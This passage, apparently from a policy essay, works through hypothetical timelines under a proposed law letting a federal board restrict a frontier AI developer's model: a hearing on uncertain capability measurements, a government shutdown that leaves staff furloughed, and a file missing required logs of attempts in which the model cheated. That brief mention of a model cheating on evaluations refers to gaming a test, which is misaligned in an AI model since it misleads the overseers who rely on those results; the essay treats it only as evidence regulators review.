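It asks for a hearing on 1 May, and the officer must rule by 21 May. The staff present a measurement like one of those for GPT-5.6 Sol, with a best estimate below the threshold but an uncertainty range that extends far above it. That would probably count as reasonable grounds, so the restrictions would continue until 29 July unless the board voted again.

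The clause makes one named official give reasons that a court can review and limits the wait to 90 days, but it doesn't resolve the disagreement about the model. Wide uncertainty would also make "reasonable grounds" easy to show, so most developers caught by a tie would probably wait the full 90 days. Congress could raise the standard if it thought *H* was small.

### A shutdown

Suppose the file is complete on 1 September and the government shuts down from 1 October to 12 November, as it did in 2025. Day 60 falls on 31 October, when most of the board's staff are furloughed. The restrictions begin on 1 November. The developer asks for a hearing that day, and the officer must rule by 21 November.

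The officer is still at work because the fees pay for the post. The staff who must present the case against the model return with only nine days to prepare. If the shutdown had lasted two more weeks, nobody would have been there to present it, and a clause meant to prevent accidental clearance would have required the officer to end the restrictions.

The fix is to spend the fees on a small team that can present a case during a shutdown. Congress would also have to let the agency spend that money without a new vote each year, or it could be frozen along with the rest of the agency's funding. Extending the officer's deadline until the staff came back would be cheaper, but the developer would then have to wait for Congress to agree on a budget.

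### An incomplete file

In the last case, the developer gives notice on 1 March. A week later, the staff tell the developer that the logs of attempts in which the model cheated are missing, although they are on the published list. On 25 March it sends unreadable files, and three days later the hearing officer agrees that they are unusable.

The 30 days end on 31 March, so the restrictions start on 1 April. The developer delivers usable logs on 20 April. The file is now complete, which lifts the restriction on research and starts the board's 60 days. The board must decide by 19 June.

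The developer has lost 19 days of research with its new model and could have avoided losing any. If the law had only kept the clock from starting until the file was complete, the developer could have kept using the model for research in the meantime, and it might have decided never to complete the file.

Fairness is harder to achieve when the board discovers on day 50 that it needs a test nobody thought to put on the list. The officer can stop the clock for 20 days, and the developer keeps using the model for research during that time. If the test takes 40 days, the board must either decide without the results or let the restrictions begin, even though the developer supplied everything the law required.
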